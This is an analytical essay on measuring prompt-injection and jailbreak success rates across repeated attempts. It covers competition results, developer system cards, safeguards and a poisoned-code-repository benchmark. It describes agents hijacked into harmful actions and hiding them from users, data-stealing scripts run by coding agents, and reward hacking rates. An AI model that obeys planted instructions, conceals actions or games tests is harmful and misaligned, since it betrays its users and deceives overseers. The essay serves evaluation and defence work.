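Measuring a 1,000-attempt rate directly takes at least 1,000 runs of every scenario. SABER, a method proposed by Feng and colleagues, predicts the rate from fewer runs by assuming a shape for the distribution of success probabilities. They tested it on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chat model answer a harmful request, and not on agents, but the mathematics is the same.

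The assumed shape is a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The density at p is proportional to p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1), and the mean is α/(α + β). A small α piles up requests near zero, where the attack almost never works, and a small β piles them up near one. Averaging (1 − p)^k over this distribution gives the share of requests that remain unbroken after k attempts. For large k, this share is close to

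Γ(α + β) / Γ(β) × k^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The important part is k^(−α). Ten times as many attempts multiply the unbroken share by 10^(−α), so a larger α means that requests give way faster. (One passage in the paper gets this backwards, but the formulas are right.)

Two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini had fitted α values of 0.16 and 0.37, so a tenfold increase in attempts would leave 69% and 43% of the unbroken requests still unbroken, respectively. The attack with the larger α was less successful on a single attempt, so a test with one attempt per request would have ranked it below the other. But it had overtaken the other by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts it had broken 93% of requests, compared with 75%.

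To make a prediction, Feng and colleagues attempt each request n times and fit α and β to the numbers of successes. They then multiply the share of requests still unbroken after n attempts by (n/k)^α. They tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with twelve combinations of attack, model and scorer. They generated 10,000 attempts per request to obtain a nearly exact 1,000-attempt rate, then predicted that rate from 100 attempts per request. The predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. Putting each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k gave an average error of 12.0 points, largely because the formula gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts zero chance of ever succeeding.

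SABER makes the opposite assumption, that no request is immune. It uses a beta distribution, which puts no weight on a probability of exactly zero, so the predicted rate approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. But some agents are immune to some attacks. One of the defences that Debenedetti and colleagues tested makes the agent choose its tools before it reads any untrusted data. If it has chosen only tools for reading email, an attack that requires it to send an email will fail however often the attacker tries. Feng and colleagues describe an extension with a separate share of unbreakable requests, but if all n attempts fail, the results are the same whether the true probability of success is zero or one in 100,000.

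CAISI's averages show how much the assumption can matter. A beta distribution with α = 0.225 and β = 0.170 also reproduces 57% on one attempt and 80% over 25 attempts. The table compares it with the two mixtures described earlier.

| Success probabilities across scenarios | 25 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for a fifth, 71% for the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Beta distribution | 80% | 85% | 91% |
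| 2% for a third, 84.5% for the rest | 80% | 96% | 100% |

The two published averages give no reason to prefer one row over another. Success counts from many scenarios would narrow the choice, but they are least informative about the most resistant scenarios, and the prediction depends on those.

The beta assumption did not always hold in the jailbreak data either. Nine of the twelve combinations passed a statistical test of fit, one was borderline and two failed. The two that failed had too many requests near 0% or 100%, a pattern one would also expect from agents with strict safeguards. Their predictions were still within about 2 points, while the borderline case had the largest error, 6 points. Nine of the twelve predictions were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

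The method's confidence intervals reflect uncertainty about α but not the possibility that the true distribution has another shape. The main test also extrapolated no more than tenfold. On this evidence, it seems reasonable to predict the results of 1,000 attempts from 100 if there are dozens of tasks, but predicting the results of a million from 100 would be little more than a guess.

### Scoring errors also accumulate

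Scoring mistakes are the main objection to k-attempt rates, and a serious one, because a single false positive is enough to count a scenario as exploited. If the scorer wrongly flags a harmless run with probability f, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in k runs is 1 − (1 − f)^k. With a false-positive rate of 1% and 100 attempts, that chance is 63%, so an agent that never fell for an attack would appear to have been hijacked in nearly two thirds of scenarios. Missed exploits offset this less than one might hope, because a scorer that overlooks one success may well catch the next.

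Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a striking example. They put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small and old chat model, 100 times each, without any attack or change of wording. They then scored the answers in several ways:

| How they scored the answers | Requests with at least one success in 100 |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the answer | 100% |
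| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B, a language model applying stricter written criteria | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

Many answers that passed the check for refusal phrases were probably useless to an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues found that some were incoherent text repeating words from the request. A scorer with a modest error rate could produce this result. If 3% of harmless answers lacked a refusal phrase, about 95% of requests would have at least one such answer after 100 attempts. If each of 50 requests were tried only once, the same scorer would raise no false alarms in 22% of experiments, so a single-attempt test could miss the problem.

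Yet the experiment shows that repetition can reveal real failures. In the main benchmark, which took one answer per request, the success rate against Llama 2 was 0% under all three automated scorers. With repeated attempts, even the manual review, the strictest of the four scoring methods, found that about 21 of the 50 requests eventually got a harmful answer. That review relied on one person's judgement, but it would have to be badly wrong for the true figure to be near zero.

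Using a language model as a scorer adds randomness. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), at the chipmaker Qualcomm, had such scorers judge jailbreak results ten times instead of once. When they counted only unanimous verdicts, attack success rates fell by 12 to 24 points. The drop disappeared when the scorer's temperature was set to zero. The drop overstates how much single judgements inflate success rates, although Monteuuis and colleagues treat the two as equal. Requiring unanimity also eliminates real successes, because a response that the scorer correctly flags 95% of the time would pass all ten judgements only 60% of the time. Still, their result shows that the scorer's settings can shift a published rate by more than many of the differences between attacks.

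AgentDojo's scorers are programs, so they are less exposed to this problem. They can still be wrong, as the faults that CAISI had to repair in the scenarios suggest. But a faulty program tends to make the same mistake in every run of a scenario, which inflates the single-attempt rate about as much as the 100-attempt rate. Errors accumulate over repeated attempts only if they are triggered by something the agent does occasionally.

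Evaluators can also check the flagged runs by hand. A scenario counts toward the k-attempt rate if even one attempt genuinely succeeds, so they can stop reading a scenario's runs once they find a genuine success. With 100 attempts at each of 100 scenarios and a false-positive rate of 1%, an agent that is never hijacked would produce about 100 flagged runs. Reading those would take a few days and would correct the apparent 100-attempt rate from 63% to zero.

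### When an attacker can really retry

CAISI limits its argument to attackers who can try repeatedly without significant cost. Someone who sends 25 emails meets that condition, but the emails count as 25 attempts only if the agent handles them in separate runs. An agent that reads all 25 in one run may treat them alike or become more suspicious with each one. Other attackers get only one chance, for example when an agent reviews a contract once and the user then signs it.

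The owner of a malicious web page can wait for other people's agents to visit, and each visit may involve a different user task. Feng and colleagues distinguish this case from repeated attempts on one target. Here the simple formula is correct even with an average probability, because each attempt involves a new, randomly chosen scenario. At CAISI's 57%, a thief who will take anyone's money is practically certain to hijack at least one of 25 independent visitors. The 80% applies to an attacker who keeps trying the same scenario, such as someone who wants to rob one particular person.

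Attackers can also vary their approach. Debenedetti and colleagues calculated that at least one of four differently worded attacks would succeed against GPT-4o 10% more often than the best single wording. CAISI's 80% comes from repeating each attack, so an attacker who learned from failures could probably do better.

On the other hand, failed attempts may expose the attacker. The agent might tell its user about a suspicious message, or the operator might block the sender. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and each failure gets the attacker blocked with probability d, the chance of ever succeeding is p / (p + d − pd). With p = 2% and d = 10%, that chance is 17%, compared with 87% for an attacker who can make 100 attempts undisturbed. AI developers have begun to publish success rates for up to 100 attempts on their released models. These rates overstate the danger wherever someone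 would notice the first few failures.

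## Prompt-injection rates of released models at one, 15 and 100 attempts

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, collected many of the attacks behind these published rates in public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that ran for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. At least one attack succeeded against every model, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

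In each scenario, an agent is partway through a harmless job, such as sorting email or fixing code. The participant sees the conversation so far and fills one slot in the data that the agent reads next. An attack usually counts as successful only if a program finds that the agent took the harmful action and a language model judges that the agent's final reply hides this from the user.

The second test, which checks the final reply, has a large effect on the rates. About 24% of Opus 4.5's harmful actions also passed it, compared with about 53% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The published rates therefore imply that Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 16%. Gemini 2.5 Pro looks 17 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5 if the hijack has to stay hidden, but about eight times as vulnerable if any harmful action counts.

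The success rate also depends on whether the denominator is all attempts or only those submitted for judging. Participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack, and they submitted only a quarter of their attempts. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues divide by all attempts, so unsubmitted attacks count as failures.

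### A rate that depends on who attacked what

An evaluator normally decides how often to run each scenario, but in a competition the participants do. Suppose that attacks on a model succeed 10% of the time in an easy scenario and 0.1% of the time in a hard one. If participants make nine tenths of their attempts in the easy scenario, the model's overall attack success rate is 9.0%. If they make nine tenths in the hard one, it is 1.1%.

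The rates also depend on the participants' skill. The 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the rates mostly reflect what a few dozen people could do. Dziemian and colleagues tried to keep effort even across models by hiding the models' names and choosing each participant's default model at random. They also note that most models faced a similar number of people, 130 to 160, and that models with more attackers did not have clearly higher rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but the number of attackers doesn't measure their skill, how long they spent on each model or which scenarios they chose.

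Test conditions also differed between models. The published rates cover 37 scenarios, excluding four pilots, but three models that cannot process images were tested on only 29 of them. GPT-5.1 was added halfway through. Reasoning mode was off for most models but on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. This weakens the paper's suggestion that robustness rises with capability within the Claude family, where the injection rate falls from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5, because Haiku differed from the other two in reasoning mode as well as capability.

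To compare models on equal terms, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model, leaving out the computer-use attacks for models without vision. Opus 4.5 was still the most robust, with an attack success rate of 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been the most vulnerable, had a rate of 45%, lower than Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%).

Replaying attacks removes the uneven effort but introduces another bias. The set contains 344 attacks that had already worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5, and each model's test included the attacks that had already worked on it. A set with more of the attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 would have given higher rates for every model, since those 44 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the others.

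### How much information 21,000 attempts carry

The competition averaged about 21,000 attempts per model, which would be ample if they were independent. But attempts in the same scenario share a task, a hiding place and a target action, so they tend to have similar outcomes. The design effect, introduced earlier, shows what this costs. With 41 scenarios, there are about 512 attempts in each. Assume an intraclass correlation of 0.1, which means that differences between scenarios account for a tenth of the variation in outcomes. The design effect is then

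1 + (512 − 1) × 0.1 ≈ 52

and 21,000/52 ≈ 400. As evidence about how the model would fare in scenarios in general, the 21,000 attempts carry about as much information as 400 independent ones. However many attempts there are, the ceiling on that number is 41/0.1 = 410. With the 37 scenarios that count towards the published rates, it is about 360.

An equivalent sample of 360 is enough to distinguish the models at the extremes, Opus 4.5 (95% Wilson interval 0.1% to 1.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (6.0% to 11.8%). The intervals for Sonnet 4.5 (0.4% to 2.7%) and Haiku 4.5 (0.5% to 3.1%) overlap almost completely, so the sample is too small to distinguish models with such similar rates.

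The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the results for Opus 4.5 suggest a lower value. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, participants would have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios. They broke 13, so the scenarios must have differed in difficulty or in the effort they attracted. If effort was even and the probabilities follow a beta distribution, the correlation is about 0.03. The 12,000 attempts would then be equivalent to about 1,100 independent ones, and the interval would narrow to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

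The same problem affects the intervals that Dziemian and colleagues publish for each kind of agent. They give a rate of 4.82% for agents that use tools such as email or shopping sites, with an interval from 4.68% to 4.96%, and 2.51% for coding agents, with an interval from 2.41% to 2.62%. Intervals this narrow come from treating tens of thousands of attempts as independent, but there were at most 18 tool-use scenarios and 15 coding scenarios. If attempts on the same scenario had a correlation of 0.1, the intervals would be about 2.5% to 9.0% and 1.0% to 6.4%. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents did better because their scenarios came from real transcripts. That may be right, but a different set of 15 coding scenarios could have produced a different gap.

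The comparison of capability and robustness has even fewer data points, one for each of the 13 models. The correlation between capability and attack success rate was −0.31, so more capable models tended to have slightly lower attack success rates. Gray Swan's summary, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), calls capability and robustness "weakly correlated at best". But with only 13 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so a strong relationship remains possible. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* more carefully reports a lack of uniform correlation.

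### Attacks that worked once

Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates for each model and scenario, so participants could not raise their totals by sending the same text again. The competition therefore consists almost entirely of different attacks, each tried once. The researchers acknowledge that single trials may be unreliable. When they repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although at least half succeeded again on the Claude and GPT models.

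The repeat rate also shows how much the choice of attack matters. Suppose that each attack has its own probability of success p, with mean p̄. The probability that a randomly chosen success will succeed again is the mean of p² divided by p̄, which equals

p̄ + (variance of p)/p̄

If all attacks were equally good, a successful attack would succeed again only as often as any other, which for Opus 4.5 is 0.5% of the time. A repeat rate of 50% means differences between attacks account for about half of the variation in outcomes. This estimate is rough because the replay set includes at most nine attacks per model and scenario, and the language model that judges the replies can be inconsistent. Still, an attacker whose first text fails will usually do better by writing a new one than by resending it.

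Dziemian reports that successes kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate. Each success is a new attack text that worked, but it may have worked on a scenario that was already broken. After about 12,000 attempts, Opus 4.5 still had 24 scenarios that nobody had broken.

### From one attempt to 100 against Claude Opus 4.5

AI developers often release a model with a system card, a document that describes how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November, reports results on Agent Red Teaming (ART), a benchmark from an earlier Gray Swan competition. According to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, that competition drew nearly 2,000 participants and 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 scenarios. Gray Swan then selected 4,700 attacks for the benchmark, or about 107 per scenario.

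The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an attack success rate against Opus 4.5 of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Anthropic has two charts of ART results, one for hidden instructions only and one that adds jailbreaks and direct attacks by the user. The Decoder does not specify which chart it used, so the figures may include attacks that are not agent hijacking.

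If every scenario had the same 4.7% chance of success on each attempt, the k-attempt formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The published rate is close to 38% for ten attempts but far below 99% for 100. CAISI's two averages aren't enough to show whether the resistant scenarios were immune or just hard to break. The third figure for Opus 4.5 helps to tell which.

| Success probabilities across scenarios | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
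|---|---|---|---|
| Published rate | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% |
| Same for all | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |
| Beta distribution fitted to the first two rates | 4.7% | 33.6% | 85% |
| Zero for 37%, about 7.5% for the rest | 4.7% | 34% | 63% |

The beta distribution, which Feng and colleagues use to predict rates for large numbers of attempts, overshoots by 22 points. Dividing the scenarios into an immune group and a group whose members are all equally vulnerable fits all three figures almost exactly. Other mixtures would fit too, but they would also need many scenarios in which attacks almost never succeeded. An evaluator who had stopped at ten attempts and extrapolated with a beta distribution would have considerably overestimated how exploitable Opus 4.5 was in this test.

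"Immune" here means immune to the attacks in the benchmark. If 100 attempts use up nearly all of the roughly 107 attacks for a scenario, the rate may stop rising only because few untried attacks remain. Anthropic warns that determined attackers with time to refine their methods would probably succeed more often.

### Does each attempt use a new attack?

A 15-attempt rate can describe one attack tried 15 times or 15 different attacks tried once each, and the two rates can differ widely. If one of 50 attacks always works and the others never do, an attacker who picks one at random has a 2% chance of success, however many times they repeat it. An attacker who tries 15 different ones has a 30% chance.

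Anthropic doesn't explicitly say which of these its benchmark figures measure, but the evidence suggests different attacks. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic replaced ART with a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, about 40 per scenario. Anthropic defines the result as the probability that an attacker "finds a successful attack" within a given number of attempts, which suggests a search through different attacks. A UA.News article on a later set of Gray Swan results, *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, refers to "15 different attacks".

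The figures also favour this reading. The rate for Opus 5 was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, ten times as high. In the competition, successful attacks worked about half the time when repeated. If the same is true here, sending the same attack 15 times would probably do little more than double the rate.

Other tests in the cards use attackers that adapt. In the Opus 4.5 tests, an automated attacker called Shade had 200 attempts to refine its attack on each scenario. Against coding agents with reasoning on, it succeeded in 0.3% of first attempts and broke 10% of scenarios within the 200 attempts. The k-attempt formula does not apply to these figures, even within a single scenario, because the probability of success changes as the attacker adapts.

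Before the Opus 5 coding tests, Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models. Anthropic then used Shade to attack Opus 5. Anthropic describes these conditions as deliberately generous to the attacker, since real attackers rarely know the target so well or get so many attempts. But an attacker trained against Opus 5 might have found weaknesses that one trained against earlier models missed.

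### Claude Opus 5 on the newer benchmark

Anthropic reports these rates within 15 attempts:

| Model | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The drop from 63% for Opus 4.5 to 2.0% for Opus 5 does not measure progress between the models, because the attacks, scenarios and number of attempts all changed. Anthropic retired ART because its models scored too well on it to be told apart.

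The newer benchmark's comparison of Claude with other developers' models is not quite even. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some. If anything, this probably works against Claude. In the other direction, Dziemian writes that Gray Swan gave developers the attacks on their own models from the first competition so that they could train defences. If it did the same after later competitions, developers may have trained against attacks that resemble those in the benchmark.

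One attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. That difference is large enough to take seriously, but the smaller differences depend on very few successes. If Anthropic ran each attack once per model, the 0.2% rate for Opus 5 is about two successes in 1,130 attacks, and the 0.5% rate for Opus 4.8 is about six. Both models faced the same attacks, and a split of two to six could easily be due to chance.

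The 15-attempt rates are also less precise than they look. If one of about 40 attacks in a scenario succeeds, a random draw of 15 would include it 37.5% of the time, which would add 1.3 points to the average over 28 scenarios. Two successful attacks in the same scenario would give an average of 2.2%, close to the published 2.0%. The 0.6-point gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is smaller than the 1.3 points that one successful attack would add in a scenario with no others.

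Anthropic describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as two configurations of the same language model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives their rates as 2.6% and 2.8%. The configurations are not identical, so the gap may not be pure chance, but it suggests that a difference of a few tenths of a point can mean little here.

### Coding, computer use and browsing

The general benchmark mixes several kinds of work. Anthropic also tested each surface, the kind of tool the agent works through, separately. In coding, the agent edits files and runs commands. In computer use, it operates a screen with a mouse and keyboard, and in browser use, it works on web pages. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, and ten in browser use. The table gives the attack success rate per attempt and the number of scenarios with at least one success, for models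 with reasoning on and no safeguards. The first row repeats the general benchmark for comparison.

| Test | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 5.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% |
| Coding | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 7.03% (23 of 40) |
| Computer use | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 7.14% (7 of 14) |
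| Browser | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0.93% (9 of 129) | 29.7% (71 of 129) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |

Sonnet 5 came last of the four models on the general benchmark but first in coding and browsing. Mythos 5 was close to Opus 5 except in browsing, where attacks on it succeeded eight times as often. Someone who chose a browser agent by the general benchmark could therefore pick Mythos 5 over Sonnet 5, even though Mythos 5 is far easier to hijack in the browser without safeguards.

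In the browser, attacks succeeded four times as often against Opus 5 as against Sonnet 5, but they succeeded in almost the same number of scenarios. The roughly 48 successes against Opus 5 fell in 11 scenarios, about four in each, while the 12 against Sonnet 5 fell in nine, most of which had only one success.

Sonnet 5 was harder to attack successfully in a single try, but the two models were about equally hard when the attacker had ten tries at the same scenario. The difference in the per-attempt rate on these 129 scenarios is too large to be run-to-run chance. If the scenarios are treated as a sample of all those a browser agent might meet, the difference is only 1.7 to 2.5 standard errors, depending on how unevenly the successes were spread among the 11 scenarios. This is borderline evidence that Sonnet 5 would also do better on other web pages.

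All of the roughly 15 successful attacks on Opus 5, out of 2,800 attempts, came from one computer-use scenario. The 0.54% rate is an average of 13 scenarios at zero and one at about 7.5%. Without that scenario the rate would have been zero, and a second one like it would have roughly doubled the rate.

### Reasoning mode can help or hurt

Extended thinking, Anthropic's name for reasoning mode, lets a model work through a problem before it acts. Turning it on lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. The number of broken scenarios also fell in coding, from 38 to 23 of 40, and rose in the browser, from 60 to 81 of 129. Reasoning could make hijacking harder by giving the model more chance to detect something odd, or easier by giving it more chance to reason its way to complying.

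Averaging the two surfaces would largely hide this reversal, giving rates of about 19% with reasoning on and 18% with it off. Anthropic does not explain the reversal. The two tests used different attackers, so the attacks may have caused it rather than the surface.

Reasoning had no clear effect on Opus 5 in either direction. For Sonnet 5, it reduced the computer-use rate from 6.04% to 2.25% but made little difference elsewhere. In the Opus 4.5 computer-use tests, Shade broke 28.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts without reasoning and none with it. Anthropic concluded that the model had saturated the test and planned stronger attacks. However, the percentages imply only 14 scenarios, and zero successes in 14 has a Clopper-Pearson upper limit of 23%.

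### What the safeguards add

Anthropic tested two kinds of safeguard. Probes inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. In some products, an optional setting called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions before the agent carries them out.

With probes, the attack success rate for Opus 5 in coding fell from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of broken scenarios fell from 13 to 4 of 40. For Mythos 5, the rate barely changed, from 0.45% to 0.41%, and broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The probes are unlikely to have made three scenarios easier to attack, so the increase is probably due to chance. Gaps of similar size elsewhere in the coding results, such as the one between Opus 5 without reasoning (8 of 40) and Sonnet 5 without reasoning (6 of 40), may also be due to chance.

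Anthropic describes one difference as "not distinguishable from noise". In computer use without reasoning, the prompt-injection rate for Opus 5 rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when the probes were on, which was a single extra success in 2,800 attempts. But in its tables, Anthropic marks the best score in each column without regard to the margin of error.

Auto mode had a much larger effect in the browser. No attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 in any of the 129 scenarios. Mythos 5's rate fell from 29.7% to zero, which shows that little of the final result depended on the model's own resistance. An attack still succeeded against Opus 4.8 in one scenario.

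If the scenarios are independent, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit for 0 of 129 is 2.8%, so up to about one browser scenario in 36 might still be exploited within ten attempts. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would lower the limit to 0.29% per attempt, but ten attempts at the same scenario are too similar to justify that. Pooling the results with and without reasoning, neither of which includes a successful attack, doesn't justify a lower limit either, because both come from the same 129 scenarios.

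Neither limit applies to other kinds of attack. Anthropic does not say whether the professional attackers who wrote these were trying to get past auto mode. If they wrote the attacks against unprotected models, someone who studies the safeguards could write more effective ones.

Anthropic also published no browser rate for probes without auto mode, a configuration that people use. Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran the browser tests, always has probes, even when auto mode is off. Anthropic switched the probes off for one column of the table and turned auto mode on for the other. With probes alone, the rate for Opus 5 probably lies between 0% and 3.70%.

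Browser figures from different cards are not comparable either. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported a browser rate of 1.4% with its improved safeguards and 8.0% without safeguards. It counted only attacks that the agent encountered, so models that took different routes through a website faced different attacks. For Opus 5, it chose environments in which the agent always sees the attack. It also replaced the scorer, a language model that sometimes raised false alarms, with a program. The improvement from 1.4% to 0% may be real, but these changes could account for part of it.

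### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Most of the figures above come from a developer testing its own models. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models from many developers on 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan pays for the public assessments itself and keeps control of the conclusions, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

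The tracker gives the probability that an attacker hijacks an agent within 15 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rates, at 2.3% and 2.5%, and the rates for Anthropic's models were slightly higher. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also reports 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Nemotron and other models with openly published weights were generally easier to hijack than closed ones.

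Argon's 2.3% may not be comparable with the 2.0% that Anthropic reported for Opus 5 in July, because the tracker may use different attacks or scenarios. Even if those were identical, a difference of 0.3 points would be very weak evidence that Opus 5 is still ahead.

The tracker also measures reward hacking, in which the agent gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. The models rank quite differently on this measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 had 4.1%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%, although two other Google models led the hijacking test. A single yes-or-no result per scenario could only give multiples of 4%, so Gray Swan must have run scenarios more than once or used a finer score.

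### Can small gaps rank models?

How many scenarios would it take to tell two models apart? In the worst case, each scenario either always or never gives way within 15 attempts, and each model faces its own sample of scenarios. With the same error rates as in the earlier formula for comparing two agents, detecting a true difference Δ between rates p₁ and p₂ then takes about

(2.8/Δ)² × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) )

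scenarios per model.

| Comparison within 15 attempts | Gap | Scenarios needed per model (worst case) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (2.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (20.0%) | 18 points | 44 |
| Opus 5 (2.0%) and Opus 4.8 (5.5%) | 3.5 points | 460 |
| Opus 5 (2.0%) and Mythos 5 (2.6%) | 0.6 points | 9,800 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (2.3%) and Carbon (2.5%) | 0.2 points | 92,000 |

Testing both models on the same scenarios, as Gray Swan does, reduces these numbers, perhaps by a lot, because a hard scenario is usually hard for both. But the third number would have to fall by a factor of 350 for 28 scenarios to be enough. Repeating every attack several times would be an easy way to show how much the rates vary by chance, but it would not make up for having only 28 scenarios.

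Even a well-established gap between models may not hold for other attacks. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes a test of 15 models in which users attacked the models directly, so it did not measure agent hijacking. The models ranked differently on single messages than on longer conversations. Longer attacks worked better against most models, but against Amazon's Nova Micro they succeeded 30.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for single messages.

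The published figures support a division into three broad groups. Within 15 attempts, the most robust models have rates of a few percent, Muse Spark and the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models have rates from about 16% to 44%, and the weakest open models have rates above 60%. Rates in the first group are too close to rank its models. Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 all have a rate of zero for browser work with auto mode on, so someone choosing among them for that use could reasonably decide on price or ability instead.

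## Poisoned code repositories: a separate rate for each type of task

Attack success rates varied with the attacker's goal in CAISI's tests and with the surface in Anthropic's. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) held the attacker's goal fixed and varied what the user asks for. Its benchmark, CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos), puts a coding agent to work in a repository (the folder of files that makes up a software project) where an attacker has hidden a data-stealing script. The user doesn't know about the script and asks the agent to prepare the environment (install and build the project), run the project's tests, fix a reported bug or add a feature.

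The agent is the victim, and a run counts as exploited if a planted secret reaches a simulated attacker's server. This differs slightly from the hijacking in earlier sections, because the agent only has to run the poisoned file while working and doesn't have to obey an instruction.

The main experiment used OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.4. Zhu and colleagues combined the four tasks with four ways of wording the request and three sets of standing instructions for the agent (none, productivity advice, or the same advice plus security rules). Each of the 48 combinations, or cells, had 40 runs, because the researchers poisoned each of 20 real repositories in two ways and ran the agent once on each version. That makes 1,920 runs, about 480 per task. The researchers used their budget to vary the conditions rather than repeat runs, which is a sound way to estimate an average.

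| Task | Attack success rate | 95% Wilson interval | Runs in which the agent raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests | 45.5% | 41.1% to 50.0% | 9.4% |
| Preparing the environment | 24.9% | 21.2% to 28.9% | 34.9% |
| Adding a feature | 14.8% | 11.9% to 18.2% | 1.5% |
| Fixing a bug | 8.6% | 6.4% to 11.5% | 1.3% |

The highest rate is 5.3 times the lowest (the paper reports 4.5 times, which doesn't match its figures). The intervals treat all runs as independent, although each task's 480 runs come from the same 20 repositories. If differences between repositories account for a fifth of the variation, the design effect is 5.6, and 480 runs are only as informative as about 86 independent ones. The interval then widens to 35–56% for running tests and to 4–16% for fixing bugs. These two intervals still don't overlap, but those for preparing the environment and adding a feature would,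 so the order of those two tasks is less certain for other repositories.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the low rates for bugs and features to the fact that an agent editing selected files has less reason to run the poisoned one. This is plausible, and these tasks can fairly be compared with running tests because the script is in a test file in all three. For preparing the environment, the script is in a configuration file. The researchers think that agents inspect configuration files but run test files without inspecting them. In runs without standing instructions, agents that had opened the poisoned file were exploited 26% of the time when preparing the environment and 51% of the time when running tests. But the task and the type of file both changed, so either could explain the difference. The published rates also imply that about half of the environment runs in which the agent never opened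 the file still ended in an exploit.

Running tests was also the riskiest task in three smaller experiments with other agents or models, though only narrowly with OpenCode, an open-source agent. The overall exploitation rates were much less consistent. GPT-5.4 was exploited in 22.6% of runs in Codex and 7.7% in OpenCode, so the software around the model matters a lot. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 6.6%, but the paper's inventory records no completed tasks in its 610 runs. Either the completion check or the agent was broken, and an agent that does little work gives a poisoned file few chances to run.

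### The overall rate depends on the mix of tasks

An overall exploitation rate is a weighted sum of the rates in the strata:

p = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + … + W_H p_H

Here p_h is the rate in stratum h, W_h is that stratum's share of the work, and the shares add up to one. The four rates in CIPR, from 1,920 runs of one agent, average 23.5% with equal weights. The same runs give an overall rate of 14.5% for a team whose requests are 70% bug fixes and 10% each of the other three tasks, and 36.7% if running tests makes up the 70% instead.

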